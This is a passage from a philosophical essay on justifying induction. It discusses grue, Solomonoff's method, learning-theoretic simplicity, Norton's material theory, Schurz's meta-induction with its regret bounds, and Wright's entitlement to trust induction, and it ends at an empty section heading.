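The essay reports a possible defence by Qiaochu Yuan, based on counting. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 99 competing hypotheses can each have a probability above 1%. If there is no limit to how complicated hypotheses can be, every hypothesis beyond some level of complexity falls below 1%. This is correct, but it proves very little because it holds for any definition of complexity. Someone can give "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 0.9 and "all emeralds are green" 0.001 without breaking the rule, since only the very complicated hypotheses have to be improbable.

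A commenter on *Justifying Induction* offers a stronger counting argument, which gives every *description* of a world equal probability. Suppose a description is 100 bits long. If ten bits can generate the pattern we see, the other ninety can take any values, so about one description in a thousand produces the pattern. If the pattern needs forty bits, only about one in a trillion does. Simple patterns therefore start with much higher probability, as they do in mathematician Ray Solomonoff's prediction method. But we could equally well give every *history* the same probability, which leads back to the even prior. Indifference alone therefore doesn't establish the preference for simplicity.

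Both arguments also need a language in which to measure complexity. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter sentence. The essay's author accepts that a preference for "blue" over "grue" still has to be justified. The choice of language makes little difference to the total length of a description when the record is long. But the two hypotheses here may differ by only a few bits, and no observation before *t* can correct someone who started with the wrong language.

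### The fewest changes of mind

Learning theorists have tried to choose between green and grue without relying on language or prior probabilities. The philosopher Kevin Kelly (not the John Kelly of the gambling theorem) traces their field to Reichenbach. In *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* (1991), he writes that the pragmatic vindication has almost no following among philosophers, but that it inspired a more formidable theory of which methods reliably reach the truth.

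The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the theory to emeralds. Suppose that either every emerald is green, or emeralds are green up to some point and blue from then on, with one grue hypothesis for each possible switching point. A person who expects green until a blue emerald turns up will always reach the truth, but one who always expects the switch to come next will never reach it if every emerald is green. The first strategy works even if there is a switch, because the first blue emerald reveals the switching point.

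This alone is no improvement on Reichenbach, since a person could still project grue for any finite time. Learning theorists therefore add a second aim, which is to minimize the maximum number of times a person might have to change their mind. Only a person who projects green, or who declines to commit, can be sure of changing their mind no more than once. If someone sees one green emerald and concludes that the third will be the first blue one, a green third emerald will force them to change their mind, eventually to "all emeralds are green". If a blue emerald then appears, they will have to change it again.

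People who speak of grue and bleen would count the same changes of mind. Given the permitted possibilities, a blue emerald would prove one of the grue hypotheses, but no number of green emeralds would prove that all are green. Learning theorists use this difference to define simplicity. They first remove every hypothesis that some finite record could prove, then every hypothesis that a finite record could prove once the first group is gone, and so on. The hypotheses that last longest count as the simplest. A theorem then shows that anyone who minimises changes of mind must choose the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, if they choose one at all.

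This is the best answer so far to Salmon's complaint that convergence does not constrain the short run. It recommends a conjecture after a single emerald has been observed, and in this example a person who follows it makes at most one wrong prediction.

The result depends on which histories are possible. If we swap green and blue after the hundredth emerald in every permitted history, the list still includes "all emeralds are green" and the grue hypothesis on which the switch comes after the hundredth, but their roles are reversed. A green emerald at number 101 would now prove that all are green, whereas nothing could prove the grue hypothesis. Someone who wants to minimise changes of mind should then expect the 101st emerald to be blue. Oliver Schulte and David Chart have described other versions of the riddle in which the theory favours grue. A hundred green emeralds are compatible with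 both lists, so we need some other reason to adopt the original one.

One can also question the aim. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly suggest aiming only to never give up a true hypothesis for a false one. This goal is easier to defend, since there is nothing regrettable about abandoning an error. But this weaker aim no longer rules out grue, because a person can predict a switch to blue as often as they like, replacing one false grue hypothesis with another, provided that they never abandon "all emeralds are green" once they have adopted it. Making few changes of mind may also be little comfort if the stakes are high, since someone who expects every loaf to nourish them may change their mind only once, after eating a poisonous one.

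### Local facts

John Norton thinks that philosophers have failed to find the right general rule because there isn't one. In a draft chapter called *The Problem of Induction*, Norton (2021) quotes John Stuart Mill's question of why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation, when in other cases countless instances without an exception are not. Norton answers that facts about the subject matter justify an induction, not its form. For example, a chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can generalise to all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element usually share their physical properties. A few samples of wax don't support such a generalisation, because waxes are mixtures of varying composition.

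The theory easily accounts for emeralds. They owe their colour to traces of chromium or vanadium, and this chemistry doesn't depend on when someone first examines the stone. The theory also explains why a white ball should lower our expectations for one urn and raise them for another, since the two urns were filled differently.

Norton rejects the objection that this only replaces Hume's circle with a regress. He argues that justifying these facts doesn't require ever more general principles. Results in a mature science support one another in many directions, and scientists start by adopting a hypothesis provisionally and testing it later. This network of support contains circles, but Norton holds that a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined, and that scientists routinely deal with both problems.

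Grue, however, seems to be a case where the facts remain undetermined and ordinary investigation can't settle them. Every law of chemistry has a possible counterpart that agrees with it until *t* and differs afterwards. These counterparts support one another as well as the originals do, and they fit every experiment performed so far. A jeweller who already trusts chemistry has good reason to expect green emeralds, but someone who has accepted only that the past carries information about the future has no reason yet to trust one set of laws over the other.

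## Can the argument be repaired by hedging or by following the best method?

A gambler who stakes everything on one pattern can lose nearly all of it if the pattern fails, but a more cautious gambler can divide the stake. Suppose someone betting on a coin at even odds thinks it might tend to repeat, tend to switch or do neither. They split 1 unit equally among three accounts and never move money between them. They keep the first account in cash. With the second, they always bet 80% of the balance on a repeat and 20% on a switch, which is the best strategy if *r* is 0.8. With the third, they do the reverse, which is best if *r* is 0.2. The table shows how much money each kind of gambler has after a hundred tosses.

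| | 80 repeats | 50 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the 80–20 bet | 235 million | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Stake divided three ways | 78 million | 0.33 | 78 million |
| Everything in cash | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gambler who divides the stake keeps a third in cash, so they never lose more than log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, however long they play. If either pattern holds, they are at most 1.58 bits behind someone who bet everything on it from the start, and their growth rate approaches the same 0.278 bits a round.

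Hedging can make the possible loss much smaller. A bettor who keeps 99% in cash and puts half a percent in each of the other accounts can never lose more than 1% of the stake, and eighty repeats in a hundred tosses still leave the bettor with about 1.2 million. But hedging can't reduce the possible loss to zero, because at even odds any method that makes money in one history loses some in another. A defender of induction can therefore promise only that the possible loss is as small as anyone likes, provided that keeping the record costs nothing.

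The gambler is promised a gain only on patterns that have a matching account. If *r* is 0.6, adjacent tosses share 0.029 bits, but the 80–20 bet stakes too much to profit from them. Both betting accounts shrink towards nothing, and the gambler ends up with a third of the original stake.

The limit on losses also applies only to the original stake. Suppose forty of the first fifty tosses are repeats, and the gambler has about 5,100 units. If the coin then starts switching, and only ten of the next fifty tosses are repeats, the gambler is left with a third of a unit. That is within the guarantee, but they have lost almost everything they had when the pattern changed.

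### What the balances can settle

The account balances also measure evidence. After eighty repeats in a hundred tosses, the account that bets on repeats holds 235 million times as much as the cash account. By Bayes's rule, this is also the factor by which the record has raised the odds that *r* is 0.8 rather than 0.5.

Experience favors "induction works" over only some of the hypotheses covered by "induction doesn't work". The record counts heavily against the hypothesis that the tosses were random all along, but not against a grue-like hypothesis on which the coin tended to repeat for exactly a hundred tosses and will tend to switch from now on. An account that bet on the grue-like hypothesis would have grown just as much as one that bet on the coin always tending to repeat, so the gambler's next bet would depend on how much they had put into each account at the start.

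### Covering every computable pattern

A gambler can add as many accounts as they like. If strategy *i* starts with a share *w*(*i*) of the stake, the gambler always has at least *w*(*i*) times what they would have had by putting everything on that strategy, so they are never more than log₂ (1/*w*(*i*)) bits behind it. Sterkenburg proves the equivalent result for forecasts, where the penalty is the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With a million strategies and equal shares, the gambler is at most 20 bits behind the best one, or 0.02 bits a round over a thousand rounds. The list of strategies can even be infinite if the shares shrink fast enough, for example ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

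Ray Solomonoff's method divides the stake among all the strategies a computer program can carry out, giving a strategy whose program is *L* bits long a share of about 2 to the power −*L*. If a 100-bit program could predict every toss correctly, a gambler following it would double their money each time, and a gambler using Solomonoff's method would fall at most about a hundred doublings behind. Rathmanner and Hutter argue for this method and cite earlier work arguing that it essentially solves the problem of induction.

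The guarantee doesn't require nature to follow a computable pattern. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". If people can use only methods that a program can carry out, a mixture that does nearly as well as every program will do well whenever any usable method does. This is close to what Reichenbach wanted to prove about induction.

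The mixture is not a usable method, because no program can calculate its predictions. This follows from Hilary Putnam's argument, which shows that every computable method fails on some computable sequence, whereas Solomonoff's mixture does well on all of them. A program can calculate approximations that eventually get closer, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Sterkenburg points out that a forecaster has to stop calculating at some point and announce a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable method, which will fail on some computable sequence, and if no program can decide, it is hard to see how a person could.

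The shares also depend on the choice of programming language. For any two suitable languages, there is a limit to how far apart the gamblers' fortunes can get, but some pairs of languages make this limit as large as we like. The shortest program might be "always heads" in one language and "heads for a thousand tosses, then tails" in another.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything here, although many people see Solomonoff's preference for short programs as support for Occam's razor. His reason is that the guarantee only requires every strategy to have *some* share of the stake. He seems to be right. A gambler could swap the shares of the thousand shortest programs with those of a thousand much longer ones and still have a guarantee of the same form, although the sizes of the possible shortfalls would change.

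### The clairvoyant

A method can also succeed without finding any pattern in the record. Reichenbach assumed that no method can predict successfully if frequencies have no limits, but Briesen gives a counterexample. Suppose the death rate among people who eat death caps swings up and down forever, so the straight rule never settles on an estimate. A soothsayer could still foresee whether each person who eats one will die.

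Reichenbach knew about this objection. In a passage that Pitts quotes, he says that a clairvoyant might be an impostor, so we have to compare their forecasts with what happens. If they match well, we infer *by induction* that the clairvoyant will continue to be right. A reliable clairvoyant would therefore create a new regularity, a high frequency of correct forecasts, which we would find by using the straight rule.

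This reply uses induction at two levels, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms distinguished more clearly than Reichenbach had. Object-induction is induction applied to events, such as deaths from eating death caps. Meta-induction is induction applied to the track records of prediction methods. In the soothsayer's world, meta-induction leads us to listen to the soothsayer, while object-induction keeps producing useless estimates of the death rate. Reichenbach's reply supports meta-induction, but he had set out to justify object-induction, and he never explained how to get from the first to the second.

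Briesen describes two ways of filling this gap. The one he develops applies the straight rule to track records. He calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. If there is a reliable method, the straight rule will eventually identify it, and if there isn't, no procedure can find one. The second claim, unlike Reichenbach's original one, is true by definition, so the soothsayer is no longer a counterexample. Briesen then applies the straight rule to the methods people actually use, and concludes that science has a better record than clairvoyants or faith healers.

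The argument is simple enough to use against someone who distrusts science, and it applies to methods that infer general laws as well as to those that predict single events. But, as Briesen admits, it has the same problems with the long run as Reichenbach's argument. If we followed a rule of treating every new predictor as infallible for their first million predictions, we would also identify every reliable method in the end, but today we would trust a new clairvoyant over science.

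### How meta-induction works

Briesen's other strategy is the one Gerhard Schurz has developed since about 2004, using results from machine learning. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, presents it as a two-step argument. He first proves mathematically that a certain kind of meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method, whatever happens. He then observes that object-induction has had the best record so far, and concludes that we are justified in continuing to favour it.

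Copying whichever method has been best is not good enough. Briesen imagines two methods that take turns being right. Each is right half the time, but someone who always copies the one that was right last time is wrong every time. The difficulty is worse if predictions must be yes or no. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers one method that always predicts yes and another that always predicts no. However a person chooses between them, some sequence of events makes every choice wrong, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time on that sequence.

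Schurz's meta-inductivist avoids this by averaging. Each method gives a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of rain, and receives a penalty between 0 and 1 for its error. In each round the meta-inductivist does the following:

1. For each method, subtract the method's total penalty so far from their own. The result is their regret at not having followed that method from the start.
2. Ignore every method for which this number is zero or negative.
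3. Weight the remaining methods in proportion to the regret.
4. Predict the weighted average of their predictions.

Suppose a meta-inductivist is 3 points behind one forecaster, 1 point behind a second and ahead of all the others. The meta-inductivist gives the first forecaster a weight of ¾ and the second ¼. If these two put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.7.

The proof that this works is surprisingly short. Let *m* be the number of methods and *n* the number of rounds, and add up the squares of all the positive regrets. For suitable penalties, such as the size of the error or its square, the penalty for an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate penalties. The changes in the regrets, each multiplied by the regret before the round, therefore add up to zero or less. This means that the sum of squares can grow only by the squares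 of the changes themselves, which come to at most 1 per method. After *n* rounds the sum is at most *mn*, so no single regret exceeds √(*mn*). On average, the meta-inductivist's penalty per round exceeds that of the best method by at most

√(*mn*) ÷ *n* = √(*m*/*n*).

With 4 methods and 10,000 rounds, the maximum shortfall is 0.02. With 10,000 methods it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Weights that grow exponentially with past success do better when there are many methods. Schurz gives their maximum shortfall as 1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*) for *m* methods and *n* rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.02 for 4 methods and 0.05 for 10,000.

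Sterkenburg shows that, with the logarithmic penalty, one form of exponential weighting is the same as updating by Bayes's rule from equal starting weights. The gambler with three accounts is therefore a meta-inductivist with three methods. The difference is that a meta-inductivist doesn't need to know how a method works. They can include a clairvoyant, as long as they can hear and check the clairvoyant's predictions.

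Like dividing the stake, meta-induction supports the no-downside argument by limiting the possible loss. If someone includes "always forecast one half" among the methods, they can do at most slightly worse per round by relying on the past than by ignoring it. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee only compares the meta-inductivist with the other methods available, and the average of those methods is useless if they all are.

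The guarantee depends on being able to average predictions. A person can forecast rain with a probability of 0.7, but eating 70% of a doubtful mushroom is not a compromise between eating it and leaving it. One solution is to choose at random, eating it with probability 0.7. The guarantee then applies to the expected score, and holds only if events don't depend on the random choice. Schurz thinks an answer to Hume can't rely on this assumption. He prefers a group of meta-inductivists, seven in ten of whom say yes, so that the group's average success comes close to that of the best method, though this doesn't protect the members who eat a poisonous mushroom.

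### From track records to science

The second step is to look at the methods' actual track records. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi 2025) quotes a book in which Schurz says that in many fields some object-inductive method has done significantly better than every non-inductive one, and that the opposite has not happened in any field. A meta-inductivist would therefore give object-induction most of the weight. Schurz holds that this is no longer circular, because he has justified relying on track records by mathematics rather than by their past usefulness.

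Sterkenburg points out that a meta-inductivist can give a method the most weight and still not do what it recommends. Suppose science has forty times the weight of each of a hundred rivals. Together the rivals have 71% of the weight, so if they all make the opposite prediction to science, the meta-inductivist will follow them. The argument therefore needs science to have been so far ahead that its rivals have little weight even when combined. This may well be true when the rivals are horoscopes, but it is a much stronger claim than that science has been the most successful method.

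It is harder to explain why someone who must predict *now* should care about a guarantee that counts from the first round. Take again the gambler who has turned 1 unit into 5,100 by the fiftieth toss, with nearly all of it now in the account that bets on repeats. They could lose almost everything if they leave it there and the coin starts switching, but they will always keep at least 1,700 if they divide it equally among the three accounts again. For someone who looks only at future tosses and wants the smallest worst-case shortfall, dividing the money again is the better choice, and it amounts to ignoring the first fifty tosses.

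Schurz could reply that a gambler who starts afresh after every toss will never learn anything, so it makes sense to adopt meta-induction as a policy and stick to it. That is true, and it explains why someone might adopt the policy before the first toss. It is less clear that this reply gives the gambler a reason to trust the record at toss fifty. They know that trusting records would have served them well so far, but to conclude that it will continue to, they would have to rely on the past.

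### New rivals and distant predictions

Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that meta-induction can't be optimal if there are infinitely many methods. For example, if there is one method for every possible sequence of tosses, one will predict every toss correctly and no meta-inductivist can keep up with it. Schurz answers that people have finite minds and can follow only finitely many methods. Sterkenburg accepts that science has only finitely many serious rivals, but argues that people can always propose new ones, so the guarantee should still hold as methods are added.

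*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) reports that the maximum shortfall still shrinks when new methods keep being added, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. This is probably because the shortfall depends on ln *m* divided by *n*, where *m* is the number of methods and *n* the number of rounds. That ratio shrinks if one new method appears every round but stays the same if the number of methods doubles every round. The restriction seems mild, since people don't invent prediction methods that fast.

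New methods raise another problem because they have no track record. We can work out what a new formula would have predicted in the past, but we can't do that for a new clairvoyant. Even a formula's designer may have deliberately made it fit the past. In his 2024 paper, Schurz allows "predictions" of past events only if the designers didn't use their knowledge of those events. This is sensible, and scientists do the same when they test a model on data they have set aside.

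Sterkenburg's main objection is that the argument justifies following science only for now. Science might lose its lead, and then meta-induction would no longer justify following it. Schurz separates this into two complaints. The first, that later evidence could overturn the recommendation to follow science, doesn't trouble him because the same is true of any scientific theory. He takes the second more seriously: in a standard prediction game each method predicts only the next event, so its success doesn't directly support a general law or a forecast for next century.

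Schurz's solution is to have the methods compete over longer intervals as well. They could predict events a hundred years ahead, for instance, or use earlier data to "predict" past ice ages, which came about 100,000 years apart. If methods that treat the order of events as irrelevant do best in many such games, he argues that we may accept the corresponding generalisation for intervals as long as those tested. He thinks biologists understand "all ravens are black" in roughly this way, and would assert it for perhaps the next thousand or ten thousand years. He concedes that meta-induction alone can't show that a law will probably hold forever. That would require an inference to the best explanation, which needs its own justification.

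This answers the part of Sterkenburg's complaint that concerns the length of the forecasts. But success over past hundred-year intervals is still a past record, and a person planting an oak today needs that success to continue over the next hundred years.

### Whose track record?

Everyone in a prediction game knows the scores, but Pitts argues that in real disputes about induction, people disagree about the past as well as the future. Most people who believe in prophecy think that it has worked. Pitts finds that the Stoics used track records to defend divination as well as science, and he gives similar examples from the Hebrew Bible. In one, ordinary military experience suggested that the Israelites would fail to conquer Canaan, but God expected them to trust his promise because he had already rescued them from Egypt.

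Pitts also notes that nobody rejects induction all the time. The realistic rival usually accepts induction but makes exceptions for a prophet. Pitts quotes an example from the philosopher John Clendinnen, in which a clairvoyant disagrees with science on only two or three occasions and is right each time. If such a person dies young, a meta-inductivist may never have enough evidence to tell whether they were clairvoyant or just lucky.

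A historian would normally dismiss a report that someone rose from the dead, on the grounds that dead people stay dead. Pitts objects that this reasoning assumes object-induction, so a meta-inductivist can't use it to remove such reports from the record before object-induction is justified.

Schurz replies that he rejects miracles because of the poor record of those who report them, not because he assumes that nature is uniform. He requires observation reports to use language that everyone can learn by being shown examples, and to come from several independent observers. He knows of no miracle report that meets these standards. He adds that thousands of religions report miracles that support incompatible doctrines, so most of the reports must be unreliable.

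These are good reasons to doubt miracles, but some of them rely on induction. We know from experience that stories change as people retell them, and that witnesses who haven't spoken to each other seldom make the same mistake. Schurz also infers that the next religious story is probably false from the number that have turned out false. Someone who has not yet accepted object-induction could reasonably ask why past liars should count against a new witness. So Pitts seems right that we can't take the record as given, even if it contains no genuine miracles.

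### Methods that agree until today

Bakshi grants the first step of Schurz's argument and raises two problems for the second. One is how to identify object-induction. Induction predicts sunrises well and share prices badly, so nobody can check its record without first knowing which predictions count as inductive.

Schurz and Paul Thorn suggest using John Norton's theory that facts about the subject matter determine which inductions are good. Bakshi argues that Norton's theory would sometimes conflict with meta-induction. When Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride, known facts about crystals supported her inference, so Norton counts it as good. But her method did not yet have a better record than its rivals, so meta-induction would not have picked it.

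Sterkenburg avoids the problem by comparing science as a whole with practices such as astrology. We can recognise science without defining its method exactly, and the argument depends only on science's past success. This is enough to decide whether to consult a physicist or an astrologer, but not to choose between two physicists who disagree.

Bakshi's other problem is more damaging. For any method there is another that has agreed with it every time so far and will disagree tomorrow, much as "grue" agrees with "green" until a certain time. The two have identical records, so a meta-inductivist must give them equal weight. Suppose the only methods are science and "science up to today, then the opposite". Even if science has been right 10,000 times in a row, the meta-inductivist's forecast for tomorrow is one half. Bakshi concludes that the argument doesn't even justify following science now.

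The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji suggested including a method of this kind for every future day on which the switch might happen. Only one of them switches tomorrow, so nearly all the weight supports what science predicts. Schurz replies that we would also have to include methods that switch more than once. If there is no limit on the number of switches, as many methods predict one outcome as the other, and science's prediction loses its advantage.

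Schurz answers that nobody has used these methods, and that they are more complicated than the ones people use. Bakshi objects that leaving a method out because it is complicated amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which assumes that the world won't behave as the method predicts. This is an assumption about the future, and the argument was supposed to make none. Bakshi is right, and the objection also applies to leaving out methods because nobody has used them.

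Schurz has a further result that doesn't exclude these methods. A meta-inductivist who tracks only a few basic methods can still do nearly as well, in the long run, as any method that switches between them, provided that the switches become rarer as the game goes on. This guarantees that the meta-inductivist will recover after a switch, but it gives them no reason to think that the switch won't come tomorrow.

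### Success that a method has earned

Huegerich tries to exclude such methods by looking at what produced their success. We can test a prediction method by hiding some of the data and seeing whether it predicts them from the rest. If ten measurements lie on a straight line, fitting a line to eight of them correctly predicts the other two. Countless wiggly curves also pass through all ten points, but nobody could plausibly have chosen one of those without seeing the hidden points.

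To deal with grue, Huegerich imagines a student who weighs a dumbbell several times during the day and always gets 3 pounds. A rival method predicts that it weighs "thrine" pounds, which means 3 until 11 p.m. and 9 after that. The student has to check the time to use this method, but the check has not yet changed any prediction. Huegerich therefore credits the success to the simpler procedure without the check.

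Most people would assign the credit this way, but it is doubtful as a general rule. A doctor's procedure may include a check for a rare allergy that none of their patients has had. The check has made no difference so far, but leaving it out could kill someone. Huegerich could answer that other doctors' experience supports the check, since he allows us to widen the set of predictions we consider. But a sceptic asks whether a step that has never mattered will start to matter, and using the rule means assuming that it won't.

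Huegerich's main argument resembles the two-column table. If there are reliable methods for a given kind of prediction, only a method that has succeeded so far can be one of them. If there are none, using a method that has succeeded does no harm. So if only one known method has succeeded so far, we have "nothing to lose" by using it. More successes don't in themselves strengthen this reason, though they may eliminate rivals. When two equally successful methods disagree, Huegerich says we have no good reason to rely on either until a test separates them.

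The first half of the argument is true only because Huegerich requires a reliable method to work for the whole class of predictions, including those already made. Someone who has to predict something today needs a method that will work from now on, and a method that has failed until now could do that. The second half ignores what one can lose by betting on a useless method when one could have declined to bet.

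## Does a good bet give a reason to believe?

Suppose the no-downside argument works, and we lose nothing by relying on the past. It would then make sense to eat the next loaf of bread. It is less clear that it would make sense to *believe* that the loaf will nourish us, as most people do.

People often act on things they don't believe. A careful driver assumes that every other driver is dangerous, and a court treats a defendant as innocent until someone proves otherwise. Philosophers call this accepting a proposition. Someone can accept that bread will nourish them, and so plan meals and reason as if it were true, without having an opinion about whether it is. Believing it means having an opinion, and on most accounts that opinion needs evidence.

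### Reichenbach on harmless belief

Reichenbach thought that his wager justifies acting on inductive predictions, but not believing that they will succeed. He saw no harm in the belief, because many people won't follow a principle unless they expect it to work, and the belief leads them to do what they have good reason to do anyway. He attributed this "happy coincidence" to natural selection, which favoured animals whose habits of belief helped them foresee the future. He was equally tolerant of a great scientist who told him that his conviction of the harmony of nature had led him to his theories. Reichenbach thought that such scientists are really using induction, and that their convictions may help them do it well.

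But a belief and a bet can lead to different actions. Reichenbach describes a patient whose only hope is an operation. If the patient regards it as a bet, he will have the operation and also write a will, which he may not bother to do if he believes the operation will save him. Similarly, someone who merely bets that bread will keep nourishing people might store other food in case it stops, while a believer would see no point.

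### The missing probability

To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, we need a probability. Suppose a lamp costs 1 unit and would be worth 1,000 units if the sun didn't rise tomorrow. The lamp is worth buying only if the chance of that is more than one in a thousand. The no-downside argument gives no probability for tomorrow's sunrise. It can do without one only if one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, which isn't true of the lamp or of most other decisions.

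Reichenbach can supply a probability of sorts. If the sun has risen every morning so far, the straight rule puts the long-run frequency of sunrises at 1, and anyone who uses that frequency as a probability will see no reason to buy a lamp in case the sun doesn't rise tomorrow. However, the probability is only as reliable as the blind posit behind it, which is adopted without knowing how likely it is to be true, and Reichenbach himself says that this uncertainty extends to the sunrise.

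A person with Laplace's prior can do better. After 10,000 sunrises, they give the next one a probability of 10,001/10,002, so the lamp is worth only about a tenth of its price to them. But this answer comes from their prior, and the fact that relying on the past is a good bet doesn't determine which prior to have.

### The wrong kind of reason

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief. In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter (2008) illustrate the thought behind this view. If someone offers you a large sum of money to believe something, you have a practical reason to believe it, but the offer doesn't justify the belief the way evidence would. The no-downside argument seems to have the same defect, since it gives people a reason to rely on past sunrises without giving them any evidence that there will be another.

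Defenders of the bet can reply that it offers true beliefs, a more respectable reward than money. The philosopher Crispin Wright has developed this reply in the most detail.

### Trusting without evidence

Wright introduced his version in a symposium with Martin Davies, *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only food is strange, brightly coloured fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is safe, but he should eat it, because it will save him if it is edible and he will die anyway if he doesn't eat.

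Wright asks whether Crusoe also accepts that the fruit is edible. A good bet doesn't always involve accepting the corresponding proposition. In an example from Stephen Schiffer, an insurance company offers a passenger free cover before a flight. The passenger loses nothing by taking it, and their heirs will gain if the plane crashes. But the passenger clearly doesn't accept that the plane *will* crash, or they would refuse to board. Wright therefore requires a person who accepts something to act on it consistently, and not only when placing the bet. He says that a person is strategically entitled to accept a proposition if

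1. they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and
2. acting as if they had a justified belief in it is a dominant strategy.

Crusoe's entitlement lasts only while he is starving. But Wright suggests that, if Reichenbach's reasoning is sound, we are always entitled to accept that nature is uniform, because we always need reliable expectations and no other method would supply them if induction failed.

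This still isn't enough to justify beliefs about the future. In a 2014 sequel, *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright imagines someone who has to measure a table with a tape that may be wrongly marked. If it is their only tape, they may as well use it. But they can't reasonably believe the result while they remain undecided whether the tape is accurate. For the same reason, a person who uses induction only because there is nothing better can't reasonably believe its predictions.

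Wright concludes that we need an entitlement to *trust* induction. Trust, as he understands it, excludes doubt but doesn't require evidence. He had earlier thought that Reichenbach's approach could not provide this, but in 2014 he changed his mind and made trust one of the options in the table:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
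| Don't trust it | Few such beliefs, or many that don't fit with the lack of trust | Few true and useful beliefs |

An obvious objection is that nobody can decide to trust something. Wright answers that we already trust induction, and can ask whether someone able to choose their attitudes would have good reason to choose this one. That seems fair, but the table gives a reason for trust only to people who want to have true beliefs as well as to act successfully. Someone who acts on inductive predictions without believing them gets the same practical benefits as everyone else, and misses only the beliefs.

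Wright accepts that the reason to trust induction depends on what people value. Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this makes the reason merely pragmatic, so it doesn't answer a sceptic who asks whether our beliefs are epistemically justified. Wright replies that the kind of reason depends on the goal. If believing in God relieved poverty, there would be a moral reason to believe. Likewise, if trusting induction leads to true beliefs, there is an epistemic reason to trust it.

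Wright sees that this can't be the whole answer. Suppose a demon offers to teach you powerful new methods of mathematics if you first believe, without proof, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The belief would lead you to many truths, but something would still be wrong with it. Wright therefore adds that an entitlement must not compromise any legitimate standard for belief.

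Trusting induction seems to break the rule that we should believe only what the evidence supports. Wright argues that the rule is incoherent if it applies to everything. Nobody can treat an observation as evidence without taking something else for granted, such as that their eyes and memory work. He compares regretting this limit to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue.

This is a persuasive defence of trusting *something*, but it doesn't single out induction. A counter-inductive reasoner also has to assume something before starting an enquiry, and could assume that patterns reverse.

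### Avoiding false beliefs

Moretti, in *Problems for Wright’s entitlement theory*, doubts that trusting induction is a dominant strategy, because if nature is haphazard, people who trust induction acquire many false beliefs that others avoid. Briesen considered the same reason for suspending judgment and replied that people have to make predictions to survive. That reply doesn't help Wright, because people can eat bread without believing that it will nourish them.

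Moretti credits the objection to Nikolaj Pedersen (2009). Pedersen also rejected the suggestion that trust might still have the highest *expected* value. One difficulty is that calculating an expected value requires a probability that nature is uniform, and the bet was supposed to work without one.

Pedersen later proposed that we also have the goals of holding coherent beliefs and being able to see those beliefs as the product of a search for truth. The second goal requires accepting the assumptions behind the beliefs. A person can achieve both goals even if the world misleads them. Moretti illustrates the proposal with the example of trusting our senses, giving one point for each goal that a person achieves. The table applies the same scoring to induction and adds counter-induction as a rival.

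| | Patterns continue | No patterns | Patterns reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust induction | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust counter-induction | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trust neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person who trusts neither induction nor counter-induction gets their single point for avoiding false beliefs. If only true and false beliefs count, trusting induction scores 2, 0 and 0, which is worse than trusting neither in two of the three columns. With Pedersen's additional goals, trusting induction does better than trusting neither in all three. But so does trusting counter-induction, provided that its followers' beliefs fit together.

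Moretti's own objection is that many philosophers value coherence only as a means to the truth. If they are right, a person gets no points for coherent but false beliefs. Even someone who values coherence for its own sake might reject the scoring, because they might care more about avoiding false beliefs than about both of Pedersen's goals combined. For them, trusting induction is again worse than trusting neither when patterns fail.

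Pedersen doesn't think his proposal rescues Wright's view. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, explain that if good consequences are enough to make it rational to trust induction, we don't need a special kind of warrant called entitlement.

### A limit on confidence

Moretti has another argument, about how confident a person can be in an ordinary belief that depends on an assumption they merely trust. It applies to every kind of entitlement that Wright describes. His example is beliefs based on memory, which depend on the assumption that the world did not begin a moment ago, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs about bread.

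Suppose that, before trying any bread, someone considers three possibilities:

- Bread always nourishes people (50%).
- Bread nourishes people until today and then stops (10%).
- Bread fails to nourish people on some earlier day (40%).

They then learn that every loaf so far has been nourishing. This rules out the last possibility, so the probability that bread always nourishes people rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. The probability that it stops nourishing them after today also rises, to about 17%.

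At the start, this person was 90% sure that bread would not suddenly stop nourishing people after today. They are now 83% sure of this, and equally sure that the next loaf will nourish them. More generally, the prediction that the next loaf will nourish them implies that bread won't suddenly stop after today, so the prediction can't be more probable than what it implies. A good record can only raise the probability of a sudden stop, because a sudden stop requires a good record up to that point. Moretti concludes that if it was too risky at the start to accept that bread wouldn't suddenly stop, it is too risky now to accept that the next loaf will nourish us.

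Wright agrees that confidence in an ordinary belief can't exceed our earlier confidence in the assumptions behind it. In one of his examples, a person has 95% confidence in such an assumption because they are entitled to it. It is hard to see how a good bet could justify that figure. If trusting induction were never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, it would be the right choice whether the probability that nature is uniform was 95% or 5%.

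### Projects that reason requires

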